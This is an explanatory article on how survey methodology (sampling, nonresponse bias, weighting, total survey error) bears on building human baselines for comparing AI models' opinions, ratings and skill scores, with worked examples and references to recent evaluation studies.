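# What survey methodology teaches about building human baselines for AI evaluations

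## What is a human baseline, and how can it go wrong?

A human baseline is data that researchers collect from people and use as the reference for judging an AI model's answers, ratings or scores. Evaluators need one whenever a question has no answer key, such as whether the government should spend more on schools, or which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. They ask people the question and measure how much the model's answers differ from theirs. If the wrong people answer, or the right people misread the question, the model's score changes even though the model has not. Pollsters have studied such errors for decades because they face them whenever they use a few thousand answers to describe a whole population.

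Human baselines come in three kinds. The most familiar is a set of answers to opinion questions, which evaluators usually take from an existing poll. The second is a set of ratings, in which people judge texts or model outputs, for example as offensive or helpful. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for OpenAI from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts, ranked four chatbot replies to each, and scored criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The team then used the criteria to compare models in the GPT-5 family. The third is the score people reach on skill tests, where tasks have right answers. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and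 what resources they could use.

The discussion below is mainly about baselines for opinions and ratings, and it covers skill scores where the same lessons apply. Such baselines already influence how companies want their models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should act), and adopted changes prompted by the disagreements.

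### One comparison, step by step

The usual way of comparing a model's opinions with the public's goes back to OpinionQA, a dataset from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing panel of US adults. The questions covered topics from guns to personal relationships, and each poll typically had thousands of respondents. They used polls because experts had already picked the topics and worded the questions, and because the fixed answer options made people and models easy to compare.

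Each respondent chose one option per question, and Pew had given each respondent a weight, a number that makes some people count for more than others so that the sample resembles the population. The weights add up to one, so the public's share for an option is the sum of the weights of everyone who chose it. The same sum within a subgroup, divided by the subgroup's total weight, gives the opinion of, for example, Democrats or people over 65. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the human distribution for a question about the priority of more federal spending on education: 53.8% call it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% would not do it at all.

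The model then receives the same question with its options lettered A, B, C and so on. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers take the probabilities of the letters and rescale them to add up to one, which gives the model's opinion distribution. Santurkar and colleagues left out the "Refused" option and compared refusals separately, because a refusal can't be placed on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

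To compare the two distributions they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work that turns one distribution into the other, counting work as the share of answers moved times the number of steps each share moves. It respects the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to them than a model that always picks "not at all", while measures that ignore order treat the two models as equally wrong. For options one step apart, the distance is easy to compute from running totals, the formula that *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses. Take a three-point scale on which people and model lean opposite ways:

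| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| People, running total | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, which is also what moving 30% of the answers two steps gives. The largest possible distance on a three-point scale is 2, which occurs when all the people choose one end and the model always chooses the other. Dividing 0.6 by 2 gives 0.3, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.7. The model's score is its average similarity over all questions.

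Suppose the poll missed some people, and the true split is 40/30/30. The distance from the same model falls to 0.4, or 0.2 after dividing by two, and the similarity rises to 0.8. A third of the gap that the evaluator had attributed to the model therefore came from the baseline. If the true split were 60/30/10 instead, the similarity would be 0.6, and the poll would have overstated it.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. The opinions of all 60 demographic groups they examined were closer to those of the overall US public than any model's were. For most models, the gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. One model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, which no real public does even when it leans heavily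 one way. The researchers still warned against treating closeness to the public as a target, because a model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices. They called the dataset a probe rather than a benchmark, but others have since trained models on it. Jo fine-tuned a small Llama model on 70% of the questions and brought the mean distance on unseen questions to 0.13. Before fine-tuning, the model had averaged 0.22 across the whole dataset. When a baseline is used as training data, its errors can pass into the model.

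Researchers still compare two distributions but have changed most of the other steps, including how they get an answer from the model. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoid letter probabilities because models favour certain positions in a list of options. Instead, they either let the model reply in free text, as if to an interviewer, and have a second model sort the reply into one of the options, or ask the model what percentage of people chose each option. On 59 economic questions that Pew asked in 2019, the percentages Claude Opus 4.6 gave had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.267 from the human answers, compared with 0.582 for an even spread over the options. But a model can be good at estimating public opinion without being good at answering as the public does. In most of the model pairs they tested, the version with further training after the initial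 text training was better at estimating, while the version without it produced a more realistic spread of individual answers.

Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem, since the probabilities they assign to answers before reasoning may not match the answers they reach. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) therefore sampled 30 answers per item from each model. It also measured how closely a separate group of people matched the main human sample, as a reference point for judging each model's distance from that sample.

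Other studies have extended the comparison beyond the United States. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) adapted OpinionQA's method to 12 Asian countries and territories, using Pew's surveys and their weights and prompting five model families in English and local languages. The models matched public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but poorly on religion, especially for minority groups. An earlier cross-country study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), found that GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.8621, but that every model's score varied a good deal between countries. Some of that variation may come from the models and some from the surveys, and a single similarity score cannot separate the two.

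### Where survey errors come from

Survey researchers sort such problems with a framework called total survey error. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), citing a 2010 account by Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg, divides the framework into representation, which concerns who is in the data, and measurement, which concerns how well each answer captures what the researcher wanted to know.

Representation can fail at several points between the target population (the group the baseline should describe) and the final figures. Pollsters draw people from a list or panel, and coverage error arises when it leaves out part of the population. Sampling error arises because they invite only some of the people on the list. Some of those invited never answer, which causes nonresponse bias if they differ from the people who do answer on what the survey measures. Finally, pollsters weight the data,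 which can reduce these errors or add to them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, give the example of a health insurance survey that hands out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People in waiting rooms are more likely both to be invited and to have insurance, so the survey overstates how many people are insured, even if everyone answers honestly.

In measurement, validity is whether a question's wording captures the intended concept. Asking people how often they use AI, for example, doesn't measure whether they trust it. Response error occurs when a valid question gets an inaccurate answer. Eckman and colleagues describe four stages in answering, and a respondent can make a mistake at any of them: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the options offered. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues,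 2026) gives the example of someone who watches three hours of television a day but, through imperfect recall, reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. Researchers can also add errors when they clean and code the data. The CoVal team used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant criteria that participants had written, which was sensible but makes the baseline depend partly on a model's judgement.

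All these errors can take two forms. Bias is the error that remains on average if researchers repeat the whole survey many times in the same way, and variance is the scatter of the results from one repetition to the next. The standard summary of both is the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

For a simple random sample of n people, the variance of an estimated share p is p(1 − p)/n. This variance shrinks as n grows, but bias does not depend on n. The table below shows the resulting error for an option that about half the sample chooses, when the method has a bias of 6 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

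| Sample | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 6 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 people | 6 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 50,000 people | 6 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| 100 people, no bias | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A hundred well-chosen people can represent a population better than fifty thousand badly chosen ones. This matters for AI companies, which can afford very large samples. In late 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov for its Public Record survey and weighted the answers to census figures. A simple random sample of that size would have a national margin of error below half a percentage point. The state samples, which range from 232 people in Alaska to 1,902 in New York, have margins between 2.6 and 9.1 points. These margins measure only variance, so they would be just as small if the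 people who join online panels held unusual views about AI.

Variance still matters when evaluators divide the public into small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses human data from as few as 15 respondents for some demographic profiles and from 350 for others. If half the group chooses an option, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 15 people and under 3 with 350. This difference alone could easily make a model look worse on the smaller group.

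The model's score can go wrong in a similar way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) draws on the survey framework to define a "total evaluation error" for tests in which one AI model grades another. The choice of grading model and prompt adds error that more test items cannot remove. In the paper's safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

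How researchers recruit respondents has a large effect on bias. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. For the Asian surveys that Shankar and colleagues used, Pew divided each country into units such as provinces, randomly drew locations within them, and then selected households systematically. Because the pollster knows people's chances of being invited, weights can correct for differences in those chances. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up themselves, as on most online panels and crowdwork platforms. Nobody knows their chances of being included, so the pollster has to hope that adjusting for traits such as age and education also corrects for the differences that led them to join.

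Random sampling has less of an advantage in practice than in theory, because the people selected can decline to answer. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) presents results from a 2016 Pew study that checked online samples against 20 benchmarks. The average bias ranged from 5.8 points, for an opt-in sample, to 8.1 points. Pew's own probability panel had an average bias of 7.8 points. The 6 points in the table above are therefore not an exaggeration. An evaluator can tell from the label "probability sample" what kind of selection error to look for, but not whether the baseline is good.

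### From surveys to ratings

In rating work, much as in a web survey, a person reads something on a screen and picks an answer from a list. Eckman and colleagues used this similarity in a 2024 paper to introduce survey research to people who build AI models, few of whom are trained in data collection. In May 2026, the conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US pollsters' professional body, included a short course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter that maps total survey error onto rating work. The table below follows that mapping and adds detail to some rows.

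| In a survey | In rating work |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Rater, also called an annotator |
| Question and answer options | Item to judge, with its instructions and rating scale |
| People missing from the pollster's list | People who never join the rating platform |
| Choice of whom to invite | Choice of which raters to employ |
| Question that misses the concept | Label that misses the concept |
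| No close counterpart | Choice of which items to have rated |

The last row means that a ratings baseline depends on two samples, one of people and one of items, and either can be unrepresentative. A task force of the same association studied the reverse case, the use of AI in surveys. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) judge such uses by total survey error and say pollsters must disclose the tasks for which they used AI, the number of human respondents, and how people validated and oversaw the work. An evaluator who uses a poll as a baseline needs this information, at least to confirm that the respondents were human.

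Surveys and ratings differ in what counts as the truth. In a survey, the true value belongs to the person, as with the three hours of television. Machine learning traditionally attaches it to the item. A photograph either contains a bicycle or does not, so if raters disagree, some of them have made mistakes. Chew and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting habits, and passing conditions such as fatigue. They add that for judgements like hate speech, the true label may itself differ from rater to rater. On that view, a baseline should record some of the disagreement, which an evaluator loses by settling each item by majority vote.

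The largest practical difference between surveys and large rating projects is how they divide the work. A survey asks everyone in the sample the same modest number of questions. Large rating projects spread thousands of items over many raters, with about three raters per item according to the 2026 course. (CoVal has more, with an average of 16.7 participants behind the criteria for each prompt.) Three people are too few to represent a population. If 30% of the target population would find a post offensive, three raters drawn at random will all find it inoffensive about a third of the time (0.7³ is 0.34), and the data will show no disagreement. Weighting also helps little when each item has so few ratings.

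Eckman, Plank and Kreuter accept some of this for training data, where the aim is to learn patterns across many items, and ask only that the set as a whole reflect the population's views. An evaluator who reports one average over thousands of items can make a similar defence, because chance errors on single items largely cancel out. But a bias shared by the raters remains in the average. If the people who sign up for rating work are less likely than the public to call a text toxic, the baseline will be too lenient on every batch of items, and a model that judges toxicity just as the public does will be scored as oversensitive.

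## Whose answers does a baseline need, and whose are missing?

Evaluators can't say who is missing from a baseline until they decide whom it should describe. For a chatbot sold worldwide, that could be the adults of one country, the product's users, everyone in the world, the people its answers affect, or experts in the subject. These groups overlap, but they can give quite different answers. In a footnote to their 2024 paper on training data, survey specialists Eckman and colleagues ask whether the relevant population is the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects, and leave the discussion to later work.

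### Choosing the target population

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose testing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people each system outperforms. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school degree). They want a wide sample to capture the full range of human ability. They add the educational minimum because real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling.

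The education minimum changes the result. Suppose a system outscores 60% of adults who finished secondary school and 85% of those who did not. In a country where one adult in five did not finish, it outscores 65% of all adults (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 85). Either figure is defensible if the evaluator states which population it describes. The same minimum would be hard to justify for a baseline of opinions, which is not the proposal's purpose, because people who left school early have as much at stake as anyone else in public spending or in how a chatbot treats them.

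Tests of dangerous capabilities usually need experts, because the worry is that a model could supply skills few people have. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, expert performance is often the most informative comparison for chemical and biological tests, but "expert" can mean many things. Developers should therefore disclose anything about recruitment that might bias the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group. They should also report the uncertainty in the human scores and any differences between the human and AI tests, for instance if experts answered only questions in their own field. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

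Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how much an expert baseline can change how readers interpret a result. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found the model ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had roughly reached expert level. Reed and colleagues note that the virology test was easier for the model, which had to pick only one correct option, while the experts had to find all of them.

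A baseline for the whole world is the hardest to build. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a score for how closely the make-up of a sample matches that of a population. They divide people into groups and compare each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the population, q:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all groups)

If half of a population lives in cities but 80% of the sample does, the index is 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. Hadfield and Konya applied it to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI with roughly 1,000 participants per round. The samples scored about 0.99 on gender alone, but between 0.33 and 0.36 on country, gender and age combined. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because 1,000 people can't fill 2,699 groups, and even a perfectly allocated sample of that size would reach only 0.79. The World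 Values Survey, which uses probability samples and averaged about 57,600 people per wave, scored lower, at around 0.20, because its waves covered fewer countries.

Weighting may correct the answers from a sample with a low index, and a sample with a high index can still give wrong answers. It could, for example, contain the right number of young Kenyan women, all of them unusually keen on technology. The index also assumes that every person in the world counts equally, a value judgement that Hadfield and Konya state openly. They accept that a survey on AI governance might reasonably give more weight to countries with more AI capability or regulatory influence.

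### Is majority opinion the right standard?

If everyone counts equally, the majority's view is a natural standard for a model. The case for this is largely about legitimacy. A handful of companies decide how widely used models behave, and a representative sample gives a say to people outside those companies, including people who would never sign up to rate chatbot replies. It also makes it harder for the companies to pick raters who agree with them.

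But a majority can be wrong about harms that fall on other people. In their 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets, which a straight majority may rate as safe even though they harm LGBTQ+ people. The people a post targets may recognise insults that others miss, and they bear the consequences. Santurkar and colleagues similarly warn that a model matching the public would share its prejudices.

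Suppose a post targets a group that makes up 5% of the population. Of that group, 80% find the post harmful, compared with 20% of everyone else. If the evaluator gives the targeted group a weight of w, the share who find the post harmful is

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)

When each person counts equally, w is 0.05 and the share is 23%, so the majority verdict is that the post is acceptable. When only the targeted group counts, w is 1 and the share is 80%. The verdict changes at w = 0.5. A larger or better sample would estimate the 80% and 20% more accurately, but no amount of data can determine what w should be. Statistical weighting can't determine it either, because it only applies a choice of population that somebody has already made.

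Giving more weight to affected people is difficult when they disagree. A moderation rule affects both the people whom posts insult and the people whose posts the platform removes, and these two groups may want opposite things. Members of the same group also disagree. In the example, a fifth of the targeted group saw no harm, so an evaluator who sides with the other four fifths is still applying majority rule, but within a smaller group.

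Experts' answers matter most when a question depends on facts. A poll can't establish whether a reply about drug doses is safe, so the 2026 course puts expertise above representativeness for niche tasks. But many questions mix facts and values. A doctor knows better than the public how likely a treatment is to work, but has no special authority on how much pain is worth enduring for a small chance of a cure.

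Researchers may use the public's answers as the standard for one question but not for the next. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) compared how three small open models and 500 US residents rated the extent to which animals, machines, chatbots and natural things such as the ocean have minds. The models' average ratings were lower than people's in all four categories. The researchers are concerned about the gap for animals, citing research on animal cognition, but consider the gap for things like the ocean relatively innocuous. For chatbots, they want models to avoid encouraging users to attribute too much mind to AI, whatever the public thinks. These positions are reasonable, but the reasons for them come from outside the survey.

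Evaluators can make the choice visible by naming the target population before they collect any data and by reporting the answers of affected groups and experts separately. A reader who prefers a different w can then redo the sum.

### Who never answers

Even when the target population is clear, some people have no chance of being invited. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) explains that the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey could invite only households for which the bureau had a phone number or email address, about 81% of those on its address list. The bias from this gap is the share of people left out multiplied by the difference between their average answer and that of the people covered. If the missing 19% differed from the rest by 10 percentage points on some question, the result would be off by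 1.9 points, even if everyone invited replied. A rating platform leaves out nearly the whole population, so a baseline built from its members is off by almost the full difference between them and everyone else.

Other people receive an invitation and answer nothing. Pollsters call this unit nonresponse, to distinguish it from skipping a question or answering "don't know". Others start and then quit. Dropout matters more in rating work than in a survey because, as Eckman and colleagues note, raters often continue until they choose to stop. If half the raters judge 10 items each and the other half judge 90, the second half supplies 90% of the ratings. When people quit because the material bores or disgusts them, the baseline mostly reflects the raters who didn't mind it.

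Survey researchers have a formula for the bias that nonresponse causes. It gives each person a response propensity, which is the probability that he or she would answer if invited:

bias ≈ covariance of propensity and answer ÷ mean propensity

The covariance is positive if people who are more likely to respond also tend to give higher answers, and zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose researchers ask whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable. Half the population uses AI, and 80% of users find the reply acceptable, compared with 50% of non-users, so the true figure is 65%. Users are also more willing to take part: 6% of them respond, but only 2% of non-users do. With 100,000 invitations, the survey goes like this:

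| | AI users | Non-users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Responded | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Called the reply acceptable | 2,400 | 500 | 2,900 |

The result is 2,900 out of 4,000, or 72.5%, which is 7.5 points above the population average of 65%. The formula gives the same bias. The average of propensity times answer is 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.029. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.04 × 0.65 = 0.026, leaves a covariance of 0.003, and dividing that by the mean propensity of 0.04 gives 0.075, or 7.5 points. A pollster who knew that half the population uses AI could correct this particular result with weights, because AI use accounts for the whole difference.

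People who dislike AI may also avoid studies about it, but this is hard to check directly because people who decline leave no answers to examine. Researchers could test it by including a few questions about AI in a general survey, inviting all its respondents to a study openly about AI, and comparing the earlier answers of those who accept and those who refuse. Even a small difference in participation rates would matter. If the public is evenly split, and 6% of people who like AI take part but only 4% of people who dislike it, 60% of the respondents will like AI. Leaving AI out of the invitation should help, although some people may drop out once they see the questions.

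### What a response rate can tell an evaluator

The same example shows why a higher response rate doesn't necessarily make a baseline better. If both groups' response rates double, to 12% and 4%, the covariance and the mean propensity also double, so the bias stays at 7.5 points. If reminders work only on AI users, whose rate rises from 6% to 10%, the overall rate rises from 4% to 6%, but the estimate worsens to 75%. On a question where users and non-users agree, the same survey would have no bias.

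Research on real surveys supports this. In a 2008 compilation of 59 specialised studies, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias, according to a US National Academies report on survey nonresponse. Putting more effort and money into raising the response rate will therefore not reliably reduce bias. Surveys with response rates of only 10% have sometimes produced highly accurate estimates. A very high response rate, which few evaluators could hope for, does limit bias. If 90% of people answer, the remaining 10% cannot change a percentage by more than 10 points.

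Some pollsters instead use R-indicators, which measure how much response propensities vary between groups (Hadfield and Konya). If everyone is about equally likely to respond, the covariance can't be large. In the example, the pollster could detect the problem with an R-indicator only by knowing which invitees used AI.

### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

Response propensities are hypothetical, since in any one survey a person either answers or doesn't. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula from who actually answered. For a population of N people, of whom n respond, it is

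sample average − population average = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, which is large when people disagree. The middle term depends on how small the sample is relative to the population. The most important term is r, the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. The identity is the nonresponse formula with each person's propensity replaced by 1 if they answered and 0 if they didn't.

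With simple random sampling, r is typically around 1/√N. It shrinks as the population grows, which cancels out the growth in the middle term, so a random sample of 1,000 people can represent a country. When people select themselves, nothing keeps r that small. For a sample of 250,000 out of roughly 255 million US adults, the middle term is about 32. On a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, σ is 0.5, so a correlation of just 0.01 causes an error of 16 percentage points.

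Researchers can rarely calculate r, because they would need to know the true figure. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. Bradley and colleagues compared that count with the results of three online surveys that had asked American adults whether they had received a vaccine.

| Survey | Source of respondents | Typical sample | Error in mid-May 2021 |
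|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known phone number or email | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 per week | 17 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two large surveys were far too narrow and nearly always missed it. Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the large surveys were still off by at least 11 and 14 points. An error of 17 points is typical of a simple random sample of about nine people when the true share is near one half (0.25/0.17² ≈ 9). Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size, which accounts for bias as well as variance, was less than 10 in April 2021.

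Both large surveys invited people at random, so their errors must have come largely from who was on their lists and who replied. The Delphi–Facebook sample under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and its organisers did not weight for education or race. That can't fully explain the errors, because the Census Bureau weighted for both and still overestimated vaccination by a wide margin. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship, which is related both to vaccination and to answering surveys, played a part.

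The organisers of the Delphi–Facebook survey had said that it was meant for comparing places, times and groups, and that readers should treat single estimates with caution. That defends the survey only if its bias was constant and so cancelled out of comparisons, but the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. The survey's ranking of states also agreed only weakly with the CDC's in March (rank correlation 0.31), though the agreement was stronger by May (0.78).

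A biased baseline can rank models wrongly even when the bias is constant, because models that share the bias score better. In the AI-user example, the public considered 65% of replies acceptable, but the survey result was 72.5%. A model that calls 65% of replies acceptable matches the public exactly but appears to be 7.5 points off. A model that calls 75% acceptable is 10 points off but appears to be only 2.5 points off, so it ranks first despite being less accurate.

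No agency records everyone's opinions of chatbot replies, so evaluators can't calculate r as Bradley and colleagues did. But they can calculate how large r would have to be to overturn their conclusion. For Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, the middle term is about 70. On an evenly divided question, an r of 0.001 would cause an error of 3.5 percentage points before weighting, several times the margin of error for a random sample of that size.

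### Who does crowdwork?

Many ratings baselines come from crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South, according to research that Eckman and colleagues review. Rating projects can also depend heavily on a few countries. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the workers who labelled data to fine-tune InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

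Such differences cause bias only if they affect the ratings, and there is evidence that they do. Age and education influence whether raters see a Wikipedia comment as an attack, and conservative raters are less likely to flag anti-Black language. Even perception can differ. US raters are more likely than Indian raters to see a bird in an ambiguous image. The task itself can also attract people with unusual views. Eckman and colleagues imagine a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, and so is keener to label photos of possible violations and quicker to see one.

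Weighting by age, sex and education doesn't remove every difference between crowdworkers and the general population. *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* (Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer, 2025) compared time diaries from 136 people on MTurk and 156 on Prolific, another platform popular with researchers, with 468 diaries from the American Time Use Survey. The crowdworkers did less housework and care work, travelled less, and spent more time at home and more time alone. MTurk workers generally worked more than the national sample, and Prolific workers had more leisure. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics, though their exact size is uncertain because there were so few diaries from each platform.

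These habits could matter a great deal for some baselines. Someone who spends most of the day alone at home may judge a companion chatbot differently from a parent of the same age and education who looks after three children. The diaries show that a sample can match the census on every usual trait and still contain people with unusual lives, though they don't show that such people judge chatbots differently.

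### Two baselines from 2026

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, tested whether AI agents that play the part of a person contradict themselves under questioning, and gave 63 real people the same 50-turn interview. They avoided crowdwork platforms because they feared careless or AI-written answers, and instead used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others they know. Participants had to be able to chat in English. Most were in their 20s to 40s, and South Koreans were over-represented.

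The researchers recruited in five waves and stopped once the average scores had settled. The average score for not contradicting oneself was 0.89 after 20 people and 0.90 after 63. They also found no significant difference between each enlarged sample and the one before it. This is weak evidence because the samples overlap. Of the final 63 people, 53 were already in the previous sample. More importantly, a stable average shows that variance is low, not that the sample is unbiased. If every wave comes from the same circles of acquaintances, the average will settle on the value for those circles.

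How much this matters depends on the claim. The people had a better overall score than all eight groups of agents, and there is little reason to think young Koreans are unusually good at remembering how many children they have, so the comparison may well hold for people in general. But it would be a mistake to quote 0.90 as the human level of consistency, because the sample provides little evidence about older people or those who don't speak English.

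Sampling was harder for the mind-attribution study, because beliefs about whether a cheetah has emotions or a robot is conscious may well vary with age, education and religion. Kim, Street and colleagues specified US adults as the population and bought a sample of 500 from the survey company Dynata's opt-in panel. The survey ran in May and June 2023, so the answers about chatbots were already about three years old when the study appeared. Loose quotas kept the groups that reply fastest from filling the sample before others could respond. The researchers removed people who had rushed or given the same answer throughout. They then matched the sample to US census data on race, age, income, gender, region and education by raking, which adjusts a sample to one known population total after another.

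This is much closer to good polling practice, and readers can check the sample against the population the researchers named. But the census totals they used don't include religion or AI use. If people who use AI are more likely to join an online panel than non-users of the same age, income and education, their views will still count for too much after raking.

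## How much error can weighting remove?

In the example of the survey about a chatbot's reply, AI users were 75% of the respondents but only 50% of the population, which raised the result from the true 65% to 72.5%. The simplest correction is poststratification. After the survey, the pollster sorts the respondents into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

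Each AI user gets a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.667 and each non-user a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. Each group then makes up half of the weighted sample, so the result is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, which equals the true value.

The weighted result is exactly right only because the non-users who answered had the same opinions as the non-users who didn't. Suppose the non-users who took part were more curious about AI than the rest, and 60% of them found the reply acceptable. The raw result would be 75%, and weighting would lower it to 70%, which is still 5 points too high. Every method in this section depends on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded traits, those who answered resemble those who didn't. In the nonresponse formula, the covariance between answering and opinion must be zero within each group. Pollsters can't check this assumption from the survey itself.

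### What weighting costs

Weighting also makes a sample less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

With 1,000 respondents, 750 have a weight of 0.667 and 250 have a weight of 2. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,333, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,333, or 750. If answers vary about equally in every group, this formula follows from the variance estimate that *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) recommends to users of Facebook's survey data. The effective sample size of under 10 that Bradley and colleagues gave for the Delphi–Facebook survey also accounted for bias.

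In this case, weighting removes a bias of 7.5 percentage points and raises the standard error only from about 1.5 to 1.7 points. But if non-users were 5% of the respondents, each would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would fall to 190. Pollsters often cap such weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. Barkay and colleagues capped them at ten times a country's average weight.

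Weighting on the wrong trait reduces the effective sample size without reducing the error. Suppose 60% of respondents live in the north of a country, compared with 50% of the population, and AI use is equally common in the north and south. After weighting by region, 75% of the sample still uses AI, so the full 7.5-point error remains, and the effective sample size drops to 960.

Most demographic traits are somewhere in between. Suppose half the population is under 50, and 70% of younger people use AI, compared with 30% of older people. If users and non-users respond at the same rates as before, 60% of respondents will be under 50. Weighting each age group to half the sample lowers the share of AI users only from 75% to 72%, and the estimate from 72.5% to 71.6%. The sample now matches the population on age, but 6.6 of the 7.5 points of error remain.

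### Other ways to compute weights

Poststratification on several traits requires knowing the population share of every combination, such as women over 65 without a degree who use AI. These shares are often unknown, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added trait. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of education, five ethnic groups and nine regions make 2,160 combinations, which is more than the number of respondents in most surveys.

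Raking avoids this by using the total for each trait separately. Suppose the pollster knows that half the population uses AI and that 40% has a degree, but not how many AI users have degrees. The pollster first scales everyone to match the total for AI use, then scales the result to match the total for education:

| | Respondents | After adjusting AI use | After adjusting education |
|---|---|---|---|
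| Users with a degree | 450 | 300 | 240 |
| Users without a degree | 300 | 200 | 240 |
| Non-users with a degree | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| Non-users without a degree | 150 | 300 | 360 |
| All users (target 500) | 750 | 500 | 480 |
| All with a degree (target 400) | 550 | 500 | 400 |

The second step pushes AI users slightly below their target. Another adjustment for AI use restores them to 500 and leaves 404 people with degrees, and a few more rounds make both totals match their targets. According to Pew Research Center, this repeated adjustment is the most common weighting method in public opinion polling.

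Matching both totals does not guarantee the right number of people in each combination. YouGov, which has a commercial interest because it sells opt-in surveys, gives an example from American polls. Members of ethnic minorities who answer surveys tend to be relatively well educated, so raking on race and education separately often leaves minorities in the weighted sample with a higher average education than everyone else. Pollsters can fix this by raking on pairs of traits, if they know the population figure for each combination and have enough respondents in it.

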